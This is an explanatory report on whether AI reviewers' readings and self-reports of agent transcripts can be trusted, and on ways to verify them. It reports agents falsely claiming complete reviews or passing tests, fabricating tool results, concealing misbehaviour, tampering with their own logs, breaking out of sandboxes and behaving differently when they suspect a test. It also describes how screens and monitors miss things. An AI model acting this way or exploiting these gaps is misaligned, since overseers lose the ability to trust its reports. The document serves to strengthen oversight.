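### When the model had the passage and missed it

Researchers showed in 2023 that language models used information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in the middle. In recent tests, some models still showed this pattern and others hardly did.

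*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on school mathematics problems, each placed either in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of other text, with 50 problems per condition. When the other text consisted of similar problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell from 96% at the end to 8% in the middle, while DeepSeek-V3.2's did not drop. Among four newer models, three stayed within six points between the two positions, and the successor to MiMo-v2-Flash dropped by 32. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points.

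The errors suggest that the models often solved a neighbouring problem instead. In the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers for problems in the middle were correct answers to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when the problem was at the end. When Zhang and colleagues put a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token text, all nine models did about as well as they had with the problem only at the end. The models could therefore solve the problem, but whether they did depended on where it appeared. Agent transcripts probably resemble the difficult version of this test, because they can contain hundreds of nearly identical commands of which only one matters.

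Other tests show the same variety. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 extracted literal facts almost perfectly from every position, while Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle. An instruction not to make things up caused GPT-5 mini to start missing facts in the later parts of long inputs. Telling a screening model to flag only what it is sure of could have the same effect. In *MGAL* (2026), models did worst in the middle on tasks about words and paragraphs, but most of them did best there when filling in a missing sentence. Advice such as "put the important part at the end" is therefore not reliable for every task, and a reviewer usually doesn't know which part is important.

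Length still affects the strongest models, although less than it did. OpenAI reports results for a test in which a model must find a particular one of eight similar passages hidden in a long text. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the sweeps in the Hugging Face investigation, scored 91.5% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on texts of up to a million. Astra scored 100% and 96.3%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and each is the model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort. They suggest that a current model reading a very long transcript for one explicit statement will usually find it, and that its immediate predecessor would have missed it noticeably more often.

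Success at finding hidden passages does not carry over to questions about the text as a whole. Bertsch and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 did very well on this kind of test but worse than GPT-5 on their synthetic counting test, mainly because it declined to answer so many questions. Most of the models they tested scored below 50% when the input reached 128,000 tokens. When they wrote the correct category beside each short text, so that the models only had to find and count the relevant ones, scores rose by between 1 and 11 points, so classifying each text was evidently not the main difficulty.

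Reviewers can avoid much of this by giving the model one transcript at a time and using ordinary software to count the labels, as UK AISI and CAISI did. If a model reads hundreds of transcripts together, its impression that a behaviour was "rare" is unreliable.

### Noticing what is missing

Many questions in a safety evaluation are about something that isn't in the text. Reviewers may want to know whether an agent left a deleted file out of its final report, or whether it ever asked for permission. Models have been weak at such questions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens, but the best of the early-2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an average F1 of 71.2%. Three models also tested on finding inserted lines scored at least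 86% on that task. When a placeholder marked each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models' attention mechanism, which links pieces of text to one another, has nothing to link to where a piece is absent.

The weakness also appears in work that resembles an audit. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied models that check AI-written medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They made pairs of notes that differed in one fact and measured how often the model gave the flawed note the lower score, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight set-ups, the models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flawed note added or altered something, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it left something out. In practice, the model sees only one note and has no flawless version to compare it with. With false alarms held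 to 10% or less, the best set-up that Fox and colleagues could measure this way flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, hardly better than flagging notes at random.

Different wording and repeated votes did not help much, but it did help to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. This caught 24.6% of the flawed notes with 2.7% false alarms. A version that did both steps in a single call caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. Both versions missed most of the omissions. The eight original set-ups ran with no reasoning effort, to keep costs realistic, so a more expensive screen might do better. A Gemini model that cannot run without reasoning caught about 20% in one set-up, though it too was much better at spotting additions and changes than omissions.

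People are not obviously better at this overall. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so a person who double-checks a model's work may be most useful for finding what the model left out.

For a safety review, this is a reason not to ask a model whether an agent's final report is complete. The model could instead use the tool calls to list every file the agent changed, then look for each one in the report. It is also a reason to be careful with models that check other models' summaries, such as the one that made a charitable write-up worse in the Hugging Face investigation.

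### When the text is short and the criteria are vague

Models still make some errors when they have all of a short text. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which eight models and two expert reviewers classified reports of ten AI incidents in five ways, including by type of risk and severity of harm. The reviewers worked separately, then resolved their differences, and MIT compared the models' labels with the ones the reviewers agreed on.

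On severity, cause and broad type of risk, several models agreed with those labels at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other. The reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it was a low standard to match. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because settled labels are more consistent than one person's first attempt.

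The models did much worse at assigning risk levels under the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. MIT had Claude Opus 4.6 study the errors and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With these, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement with each other on all five classifications. But MIT tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents that had prompted them, so the result doesn't show that they would work on others. MIT plans to hold back some incidents in a larger study to test this.

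When MIT repeated a question, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time, against 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Consistency is useful, since a screen is hard to defend if a third of its answers change when the questions are repeated. But a model that misinterprets a definition will misapply it just as consistently.

### What "read in full by a model" can mean

If the reviewers in the invented review write that a model read all 9,600 transcripts in full, they are claiming that it received the full text, not that it noticed everything in it. The claim rules out failed searches and cut-off text, and should also mean that the model returned an answer for every transcript. The reviewers can confirm all this from the software's records without relying on the model's own account, which may be false.

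How reliable a model's reading is depends on the model and the question. If the question is whether a transcript of moderate length contains one explicit statement, a strong current model's "no" is fairly good evidence that it doesn't. A "no" is much weaker evidence if the model had to connect several scattered events, and weaker still if it had to notice that something was missing. Results for one model don't transfer to another, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra shows. A full reading is not always better than a careful filter followed by a closer look, so filtering is acceptable if reviewers have tested the filter.

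Even if the model rereads all 9,360 unflagged transcripts in full and finds no more cheating, the reviewers still need the 300 randomly chosen transcripts read by people to estimate what the model missed.

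## Can a model's account of what it examined be believed?

An analysis agent usually ends its work with a *self-report*, a statement of what it did, such as "I read all 240 files". Reviewers can compare it with the *trace*, the record that the software running the agent keeps of every tool call and its result. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,140 runs in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Their counts imply that more than half of the agents' claims to have read everything were false.

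### Kinds of false self-report

In some runs, agents claimed to have read items they had never opened. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to vet 240 files of mathematical proofs. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single file and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

An agent can also read only part of an item and report that it read the whole. On the same task, GPT-5.6 Sol received some text from every file but only 57% of the lines, and wrote that it had read all 240 files. It still found all three planted errors, so a review can succeed even if the account of it is wrong. A research agent makes the same kind of false claim if it sees only a search excerpt from a web page but cites the page as though it had read it.

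An agent can report a failed tool call as a success. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe an agent in *MIRAGE-Bench* that had to message two colleagues about their passwords. Its click on the second colleague's name failed, leaving the first colleague's chat open, but the agent carried on as if the click had worked and sent the second message to the first colleague. Similarly, an agent reviewing documents might get an error from the file reader and report that the file contained nothing of interest.

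Agents also claim checks they did not make. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines records of real programming sessions. One agent told its user "All tests pass", although it had only searched the test files for certain text and had never run them.

The trace does not expose every claim of this kind. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model corrected the faulty step when restating it, did not mention the change, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. A trace would show only that the model had received every line.

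At the extreme, an agent reports a tool result it never received, which *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) calls fabrication. In an example from a forum post, *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, Qwen3 32B was asked for Apple's share price without being given any tools. Its reasoning mentioned a nonexistent price tool, and it answered $193.67. Across the five models in the post, the rate of false claims about tool use ranged from 0% to 16.7%. But the post covers only 148 trials, with 6 to 14 per condition, so 16.7% could be a single false claim in six.

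Some accounts mislead without containing a false statement, because readers can take verbs such as "reviewed", "compiled" or "cross-checked" to mean that the model read every item. GPT-5.6 Terra, which was reviewing a payments service for Smyth and colleagues, wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the model had not opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the model its contents. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs, but it had never opened 219 of them.

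### Error and deception

A false self-report is an error if the model lost track of what it did or never kept track, and a deception if the model has the correct information but writes something else to mislead the reader. The reader sees the same sentence in both cases, so Smyth and colleagues count a claim as false when the trace contradicts it, whatever the reason.

Even a model's reasoning often doesn't show whether it made a false claim deliberately. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied AI agents that traded with one another. About 85% of their false claims concerned past events, including 137 about payments and 70 about transfers of goods. The agents had a tool for checking the claims about payments, but none for checking those about transfers. Their reasoning confirmed bad intent in only a minority of the cases that the researchers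 flagged, and the study leaves intent "neither established nor excluded" as the general explanation.

There is firmer evidence that some models conceal things. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the reading in the Hugging Face investigation, and noted that it had cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour.

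Reviewers need protection from both error and deception because the two can affect different items. Suppose an analysis agent reports that it read each of 1,300 transcripts in full, and, to take an invented rate, 2% of these reports are false. The agent would not have fully read 26 transcripts, and reviewers would not know which. Suppose also that ten of the 1,300 contain serious misconduct. If the agent's errors are random, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of the ten is among the 26. An agent that wanted to hide the misconduct could include all ten among the 26, and the rate would still be 2%. It might also tamper with the evidence, as some agents in the Hugging Face case did with their own transcripts.

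Honest errors can cluster. An agent that stops halfway through a batch of 52 transcripts but reports the whole batch as read makes 26 false claims about neighbouring transcripts. If the batches follow the order of events, the reviewers could miss an entire episode.

### How often agents claim too much

Smyth and colleagues built five tasks in which an agent had to review between 100 and 519 files, write a one-page brief, and report how it had scoped its review. Three tasks involved program code, one involved mathematical proofs, and one involved a software team's list of planned work. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks.

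Software then checked the traces and counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to that file had reached the agent or one of its sub-agents. Claude Opus 4.8 received the list of unopened files, the agent's final message and its written brief, and judged whether the agent had admitted leaving files unopened, had not mentioned it, or had claimed a complete review. The table gives the results for five of the models and for all twelve combined.

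| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

The agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of the 1,140 runs. In 409 of those 774 they claimed a complete review, in 213 they did not disclose the gap, and in 152 they admitted it. They opened every file in the other 366 runs. They therefore claimed a complete review in at most 775 runs, and the claim was false in 409 of them.

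A claim of complete coverage was also a poor guide to how much the agent had read. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material made the claim about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. A file counted as opened if the agent received even one line of it. Agents received every line in only 19.3% of all runs, so even more of their claims would be false if "read in full" meant receiving every line.

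Models' accounts also mislead in different ways. Grok 4.6 seldom made an explicitly false claim, but in more than half of its runs it left files unopened without disclosing it. A reviewer who counted only explicit falsehoods would rank it as the most reliable of the twelve. GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed the unopened files in 3 of its 59 incomplete reviews. Wijk and colleagues gave it different instructions and software in the Hugging Face investigation, so the figure does not apply directly there, but it is a reason not to rely on that model's account of what it read.

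The false claims hid missed defects. Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the lines that revealed it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

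These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with the evidence spread over several files, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, and they warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Opus 4.8 judged each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. Its verdicts are therefore stable, but this does not show that a person would agree with them.

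The problem is also smaller in a screen like CAISI's, where the software chooses what the model receives.

### Reports on ordinary programming work

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used agents on their own software. In a typical session the agent made 59 tool calls, and its closing message contained four claims. On average the message referred to 9.4% of the calls. This low figure is not a fault in itself, because a short message has to leave out most of the work. More important for coverage, only about 5% of the claims concerned something the agent had not done, so a reader will rarely learn from such a message which files the agent skipped.

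The sessions do not yield a usable rate of false claims. A language model compared the agents' claims with the logs and found no support for 35.3% of them. A person then judged 99 of the claims that simple matching rules could not settle. The person rejected 63 of these, the model rejected 33, and the two agreed on only 56%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich regard 35.3% as a lower bound, because the model accepted too many claims, but they draw no conclusion from it.

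Smyth and colleagues cite another study of real use, in which Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 programming sessions. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes in which an agent acted against its user's wishes or interests. That is a share of those episodes, not of all self-reports, so it does not show how often an agent's report is false.

### Why agents overstate what they read

The best-supported explanation is training. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. A grader that sees only the final report cannot distinguish an agent that read 240 files from one that only claimed to. It may even score the false claim higher than an honest report that admits a gap, because the admission makes the report look worse.

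Smyth and colleagues suggest another way training could have this effect. If the training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported, the models never had to learn the difference between doing the work and reporting it. Their reports would start to differ from the work they did only later, on long and tedious tasks.

In April 2025, researchers at Transluce, an organisation that studies AI systems, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 had claimed to take actions it never took. OpenAI discussed o3's false claims that August in the system card for GPT-5, the report that accompanied the new model. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI is best placed to identify the cause because it can inspect the training, but outsiders cannot check its explanation.

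Smyth and colleagues did not test the cause, but they found that the more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more likely to disclose that a review was incomplete. This fits the training explanation better than the idea that false claims are slips, since we would expect stronger models to make fewer slips.

Agents may also describe their plan instead of their actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its final message resembled the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). For example, an agent that planned to read 240 files but stopped at 87 would tend to report 240.

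Part of that correlation follows from the measure, however. The researchers reduced the plan, the log and the message to sequences of six types of action, then scored how well the message fitted into each of the other two. If the agent carried out its whole plan in order, the log contains the plan, so the message cannot fit the plan better than it fits the log. A departure from the plan makes a better fit with the plan possible but does not guarantee it, and in the sessions with the largest departures the message usually did fit the plan better.

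A third possible explanation is compaction, the summarising of earlier context in long sessions. If all that remains is a note such as "files 1 to 80 reviewed", an agent that only searched those files may mistakenly report that it read them. Compaction is unlikely to be the main cause of the false claims described above, because Smyth and colleagues kept every task small enough for the context window of each proprietary model they tested. The proofs took up 76% of the smallest window and the other tasks at most 27%. Their experiment does not show how many false claims compaction would add in longer sessions.

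### Second-hand reports from sub-agents

An agent that delegates its reading has only its sub-agents' reports of what they read. Smyth and colleagues quote a system card in which Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

To measure the effect of delegation, Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times. They told the agent to use sub-agents for substantial parts of the work in half of the runs, and to do everything itself in the other half.

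| | Without sub-agents | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Share of planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

A review counts as misleading here if its coverage was incomplete and the agent either claimed complete coverage or didn't mention the gap. Misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183 when the agent used sub-agents, so a reader was less likely to receive one. But when a gap remained, the agent almost never disclosed it.

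The averages imply that an incomplete review missed about 23% of the files without sub-agents and about 8% with them. An agent could more easily overlook the smaller gap, which may explain part of the rise from 80.7% to 93.8%. The totals don't show whether a sub-agent misled the main agent or the main agent misled the user. They also count everything the sub-agents read as read by the main agent, which may have received only their summaries.

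### Training models to admit gaps

OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting that it had failed, according to Smyth and colleagues. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after this change, still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This does not prove that the training failed, since there was no GPT-5.6 model without it for comparison. The training may not have carried over to these reviews, because a model can learn to admit that a task is impossible, but the agents here could have read every file and hadn't opened them all.

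Anthropic has compared several ways of making models more honest. The most effective were fine-tuning (further training) on general examples that discourage deception and prompts that encourage honesty. The study concerned models that make statements they believe to be false. The same methods might help with an agent that notices a gap in its reading and hides it, but there is less reason to expect them to help with one that has lost track of what it read.

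Newer models seem to be improving, but unevenly. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has completed a task. In its card for Opus 5, however, Anthropic describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports in the main experiment by Smyth and colleagues, but it still gave misleading reports for 59% of its incomplete reviews.

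Lower rates of misbehaviour in tests are weaker evidence if models can tell they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an example involving a different kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of the scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, which Anthropic concedes makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. METR similarly worries that if a future OpenAI model misbehaves much less, it may have learned to avoid detection.

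### Self-reports as a first signal

Self-reports take almost no effort to produce, and a reviewer can act immediately on an admission that something went unread. In one run of the proof task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and gave the number it had read in each folder. It called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you". It found two of the three planted errors, and a reviewer could have sent another agent straight to those 113 proofs.

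Admissions are much less useful for finding all the incomplete reviews. In the main experiment, they revealed 152 of 774, a recall of about 20%. Reviewers can therefore act on an admission without further evidence, but they should not assume a review is complete just because the agent has admitted nothing.

A self-report is more useful if the agent is asked to list the files it read in full, the files it only searched and the files it never opened. The agent may still get the list wrong, but software can check each entry against the trace, which it cannot do with a sentence such as "I evaluated the backlog".

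## How can a model's account be checked independently?

Reviewers can compare an agent's account with the trace or with the sources it claims to have read. They can also test what the agent finds or remembers, or have a person reread some of the items. Each method catches some false accounts and misses others, and most depend on records that the agent could not have changed.

### Comparing the account with the trace

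Suppose an agent reports that it read 50 files in full. For each file, a program can find every tool call that returned text from it, count the distinct lines returned, and divide by the number of lines in the file. The table shows an invented result.

| Number of files | Lines in each file | Lines returned from each | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 800 | 800 | 100% |
| 6 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
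| 3 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

The agent opened 47 of the 50 files (94%) and received 41 whole (82%). But it received only 44,800 of the 65,800 lines (68%), because the file reader cut off the six longest files. Length limits always affect the longest items, which among agent transcripts are often the failed attempts, so the missing text isn't a random sample. The comparison also gives reviewers a list of nine files to send back to the agent: the three it didn't open and the six that were cut off.

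The program has to count distinct lines because an agent that requests lines 1 to 2,000 twice has still received only 2,000 lines. It should ignore calls that failed or returned only a file's name, and keep a separate total for lines that only a sub-agent received.

Matching tool calls to files is difficult when a single command prints forty files. Smyth and colleagues avoided the problem by searching the returned text instead of interpreting the commands. For each file, they listed the lines that appeared in no other file, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and looked for those lines in the tools' output. This works however the agent fetched the text, but it can't score a file with no unique lines, which is a risk with agent transcripts because they contain many repeated lines.

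In 17.8% of the runs where the agent received something from every file, it received less than half of the lines. Anyone who wants to write "read in full" therefore needs to know what share of the lines the agent received, not just how many files it opened.

Comparing a model's account with its trace can show that even an explicit claim is false. Claude Opus 5, reviewing a payments service, told its user that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample". The trace contained text from only 175 of them, and one of the other 46 contained the planted defect that the model missed.

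Reviewers need a similar comparison when software feeds transcripts to a screening model. According to *Inspect Scout*, Meridian Labs' guide to the scanning tool, the software catches errors on individual transcripts, and the analyst can retry those transcripts or complete the scan without them. A completed scan may lack results for some transcripts, so the analyst should compare the list of results with the list of transcripts.

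Claims about actions other than reading, such as "all tests pass", are harder to match because the program has to identify which call would count as evidence. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that links an agent's claims to the actions, files and checks behind them, and demonstrates it on examples from data analysis and programming. The links show a reviewer where to look, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

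A complete match proves that the software sent the model the text, but not that the model understood or used it.

An agent may also no longer have the text when it writes its conclusions. *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026) examined the traces of agents that were reproducing published physics papers. No agent reopened its paper after the last compaction, and only two reopened their own reading summaries. The study calls this finding "a tool-call statement, not a cognition statement", because an agent may still be using text that it loaded much earlier. A trace therefore cannot establish what the model was attending to at a given moment. It can show whether the text was loaded before or after the last compaction, which is worth recording for any important finding.

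### Matching quotations by program

Reviewers can also require the agent to support every finding with an exact quotation and its location. When they obtain the files, they store copies where the agent cannot change them and compute a hash of each copy, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents. In practice, any change to the file produces a different hash. To check a quotation, a program recomputes the hash to confirm that the copy is unchanged, then searches the copy for the quotation. This prevents the agent from editing a file to match a false quotation.

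A search for identical text rejects some genuine quotations. *GRACE* (2026), which presents a set of questions about Canadian law, reports that a model often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied. Each piece was genuine, but a search for the whole quotation would have classed it as invented. The paper's checking program therefore separates identical text, text that matches after the formatting is tidied, and fragments that each occur in the act. Questions were discarded if their quotations included fragments the program could not find.

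In a safety review, a person should look at any quotation assembled from fragments. For example, an agent might write "I copied the task description and did not open the answer key". The fragments "I copied" and "the answer key" both appear in that sentence, but quoted together they suggest that the agent cheated.

Similarity scores can be too lenient for checking quotations. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes a system for judging whether a research paper's ideas are new, uses the score 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching words and *T* is the total number in the two texts. The program in *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) calculates a similar score from characters and labels any score of 0.8 or more "exact". Suppose a transcript contains "The agent did not open the answer key" and the quotation omits "not". It would score about 0.94, so the program would label it "exact" even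 though it means the opposite.

The same program can also reject an accurate quotation, because it compares the quotation with the whole passage. An exact quotation of 100 characters from a passage of 500 scores 2 × 100 ÷ 600, or 0.33, and the program labels it inaccurate. Reviewers are better off searching for the exact words and allowing only a few named differences, such as spacing.

Strong models can quote sources accurately, but their quotations often support only part of the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from medical guidelines and quote the guidelines for every claim. A program then matched the quotations against the guidelines. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, compared with 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Opus 5 attached an accurate quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported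 only 37.1% of them.

In one answer, Opus 5 recommended that a pregnant patient take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week. Its quotation supported taking aspirin but didn't include when to start. The missing evidence was usually elsewhere in the text the model had received. When another model searched that text for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims that were supported rose to 85.1%. Zhang and colleagues also found that most models improved when they were explicitly told to quote evidence for every point of a claim.

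Someone still has to judge whether a quotation supports a finding, and a model can do this well in some settings. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, the model that judged support agreed with two human readers about as well as they agreed with each other. However, the comparison covered only 70 cases, and both readers had co-written the paper.

In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models did much worse on legal citations. The researchers replaced the cited page with another page from the same case. The models caught 38% to 61% of these replacements and wrongly flagged 10% to 44% of the correct citations. They tended to accept a page on the right topic even if it didn't state the point. Most of the altered citations came with a quotation, so a program could have caught many of them by searching the cited page for the quoted words. It makes sense to run that search first and have a model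 or a person judge only whether the page supports the claim.

A matching quotation proves only that the passage occurs in the source. The agent may have copied it from a search excerpt or a sub-agent's notes without reading the source itself. Asking for the last line of every file would not solve this, because an agent can fetch that line without reading the rest. Quotations also don't help with the 9,360 unflagged transcripts in the invented review, because no passage can show that an agent did not cheat.

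### Planting items with known answers

Reviewers can test the reading itself by adding items whose answers they already know. They might prepare 20 transcripts in which an agent clearly cheated and have a program insert them at random positions among the real ones. If the screen flags 17, it has found 85% of the planted cases. The positions should be random because if the planted items were all near the beginning, a model that stopped reading halfway could still find every one. The reviewers must remove the planted items from their counts afterwards.

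A planted item is useful only if it contains the defect and the reviewers know where the evidence is. Smyth and colleagues listed every line a reader would need to recognise each planted defect, then tested the defect on a model outside the main experiment. The model had to report the defect when given only the relevant files. It also had to report nothing when they repaired the defect or withheld any file needed to identify it. Withholding files ruled out defects that a model could guess from partial evidence.

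Planted items and the trace together can show why a review missed something. Agents in that experiment missed 1,702 of 3,420 chances to report a defect. The published rates imply that in about four-fifths of these misses, the agent had not received all the lines it needed. In the rest, it had received them but did not report the defect. More complete reading would help with the first group, but the second needs a better model or a better question.

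The main weakness of planting cases is that they may be easier to find than real ones. Reviewers who invent a transcript of cheating will probably make the cheating fairly explicit, and it will resemble the kind they already have in mind. A screen that finds 85% of such cases might find only half of the real ones. Planted cases can also be harder to find, as when Smyth and colleagues deliberately spread the evidence over several files. The share of planted cases found is therefore not an estimate of recall on real cases.

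Reviewers can narrow the difference by planting real cases from other evaluations, especially ones that an earlier screen missed. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident knew of several such cases, which would make good test items. Reviewers can also plant a copy of each item with the fault removed, to see whether the screen responds to the fault or only to the general look of the transcript.

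Reviewers should also keep the items private. Smyth and colleagues plan to share theirs only with vetted researchers, because models trained on a public copy could learn to recognise the items.

### Asking about random passages

After an agent claims to have read a set of files, a program can pick random passages from them, and a person can write a question about each. The answers should be specific and hard to guess, such as the name of the file an agent edited just after its third failed login. The agent then answers the questions with its file and search tools switched off.

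Reviewers should disable any tools the agent shouldn't use in the software, instead of telling it not to use them. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told agents to open files one at a time, without scripts or sub-agents. The six models he tested, now fairly old, never complied under the default conditions. When he removed the delegation tools, compliance rose to about 75%.

A copy of the model that has not seen the files should answer the same questions, to show how many an agent could guess. Suppose the agent answers 34 of 40 correctly (85%) and the copy answers 6 (15%). If the agent knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest at the copy's rate, then *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.15 = 0.85, so *k* is about 82%.

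A good score shows that the agent had the text, or detailed notes on it, when it answered. It is weak evidence that the agent judged the text correctly, because a model can recall which file the evaluated agent edited without noticing that the task prohibited the edit. A poor score is also ambiguous, because the agent may have skipped the text, read it and lost the details through compaction, or left the reading to sub-agents. Asking the questions after each batch of files, before any compaction, would remove some of this ambiguity.

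Good questions take time to write, and reviewers with a reliable trace already know that the text reached the model. The questions are therefore most useful when the trace is missing or incomplete, or when reviewers want to know how much an agent retained over a long job.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a similar examination for people. Independent auditors would choose a piece of AI research and question the staff responsible for it, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, development of that work would stop until they could. Such audits would also suit people who sign a safety report based on a thousand pages of agents' analysis, because a trace of the agents' work cannot show whether the signers understood the analysis.

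### Having a person read a random sample again

To check the model's labels, reviewers first lock the labels and the list of items so that nobody can change either after seeing the sample. A program then draws items using a recorded seed, the starting number for a random number generator. Anyone with the same list, program and seed will draw the same sample. A person reads each sampled item in full, records a verdict without seeing the model's, and then compares the two.

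Recording the seed is not quite enough, because a reviewer could try a hundred seeds and keep the one that gives the most flattering sample. An outside party can prevent this by choosing the seed after the labels are final.

Keeping the model's answer hidden takes some care. In Inspect Scout, people can label transcripts by hand to test a scanner, in either the transcript view or the results view. Labelling in the results view is convenient, but it shows the scanner's answer to a reader who is supposed to judge independently.

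Outsiders can check the comparison only if the reviewers keep the verdict on each item. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs about as well as the original. None came with item-by-item results for the tasks the claim was based on. In a safety review the transcripts may be confidential, but the reviewers can often still publish item numbers, both sets of verdicts and the seed.

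Having a person re-read a sample of transcripts tests the screen on real cases, which avoids the main weakness of planted items. If the sample includes unflagged transcripts, the person can also find cases that the screen missed, although a small sample may contain none when cheating is rare. The reliability of the result depends on the person's judgement.

### Who keeps the trace?

Agents under study have sometimes altered their own records, so the trace should come from software the agent cannot control. Reviewers also need to know who else could change the trace, particularly if the company under review supplies it.

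A model's account is easier to check when there is a second record from another part of the system. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), researchers gave agents a workspace containing a file that could run unwanted code. The code ran in 62 trials. The agents expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of these, but mentioned the security problem in only 13 final reports. In one trial, GLM-5.3 reported that the file had never run, while independent logs showed that it had run 19 times.

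Inspecting the workspace afterwards would have been less reliable than checking the logs, which linked each change in the files to a command. The researchers expected a file at a certain location to show that the code had run, but they could tell from the logs that in one trial the agent had written its own report there and the code had not run.

Software can keep an **append-only log**, adding entries but never changing or deleting them. To make tampering visible, it can store each entry with a hash of that entry and the previous hash, *hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *eₙ*), where *eₙ* is the new entry. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash. The company could still rewrite the whole log and recalculate the hashes, so it needs to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals.

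*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes recording such hashes on a blockchain, though trusted timestamping services and public logs could do a similar job. A matching hash shows that the record existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but not that it was accurate or complete when the software wrote it.

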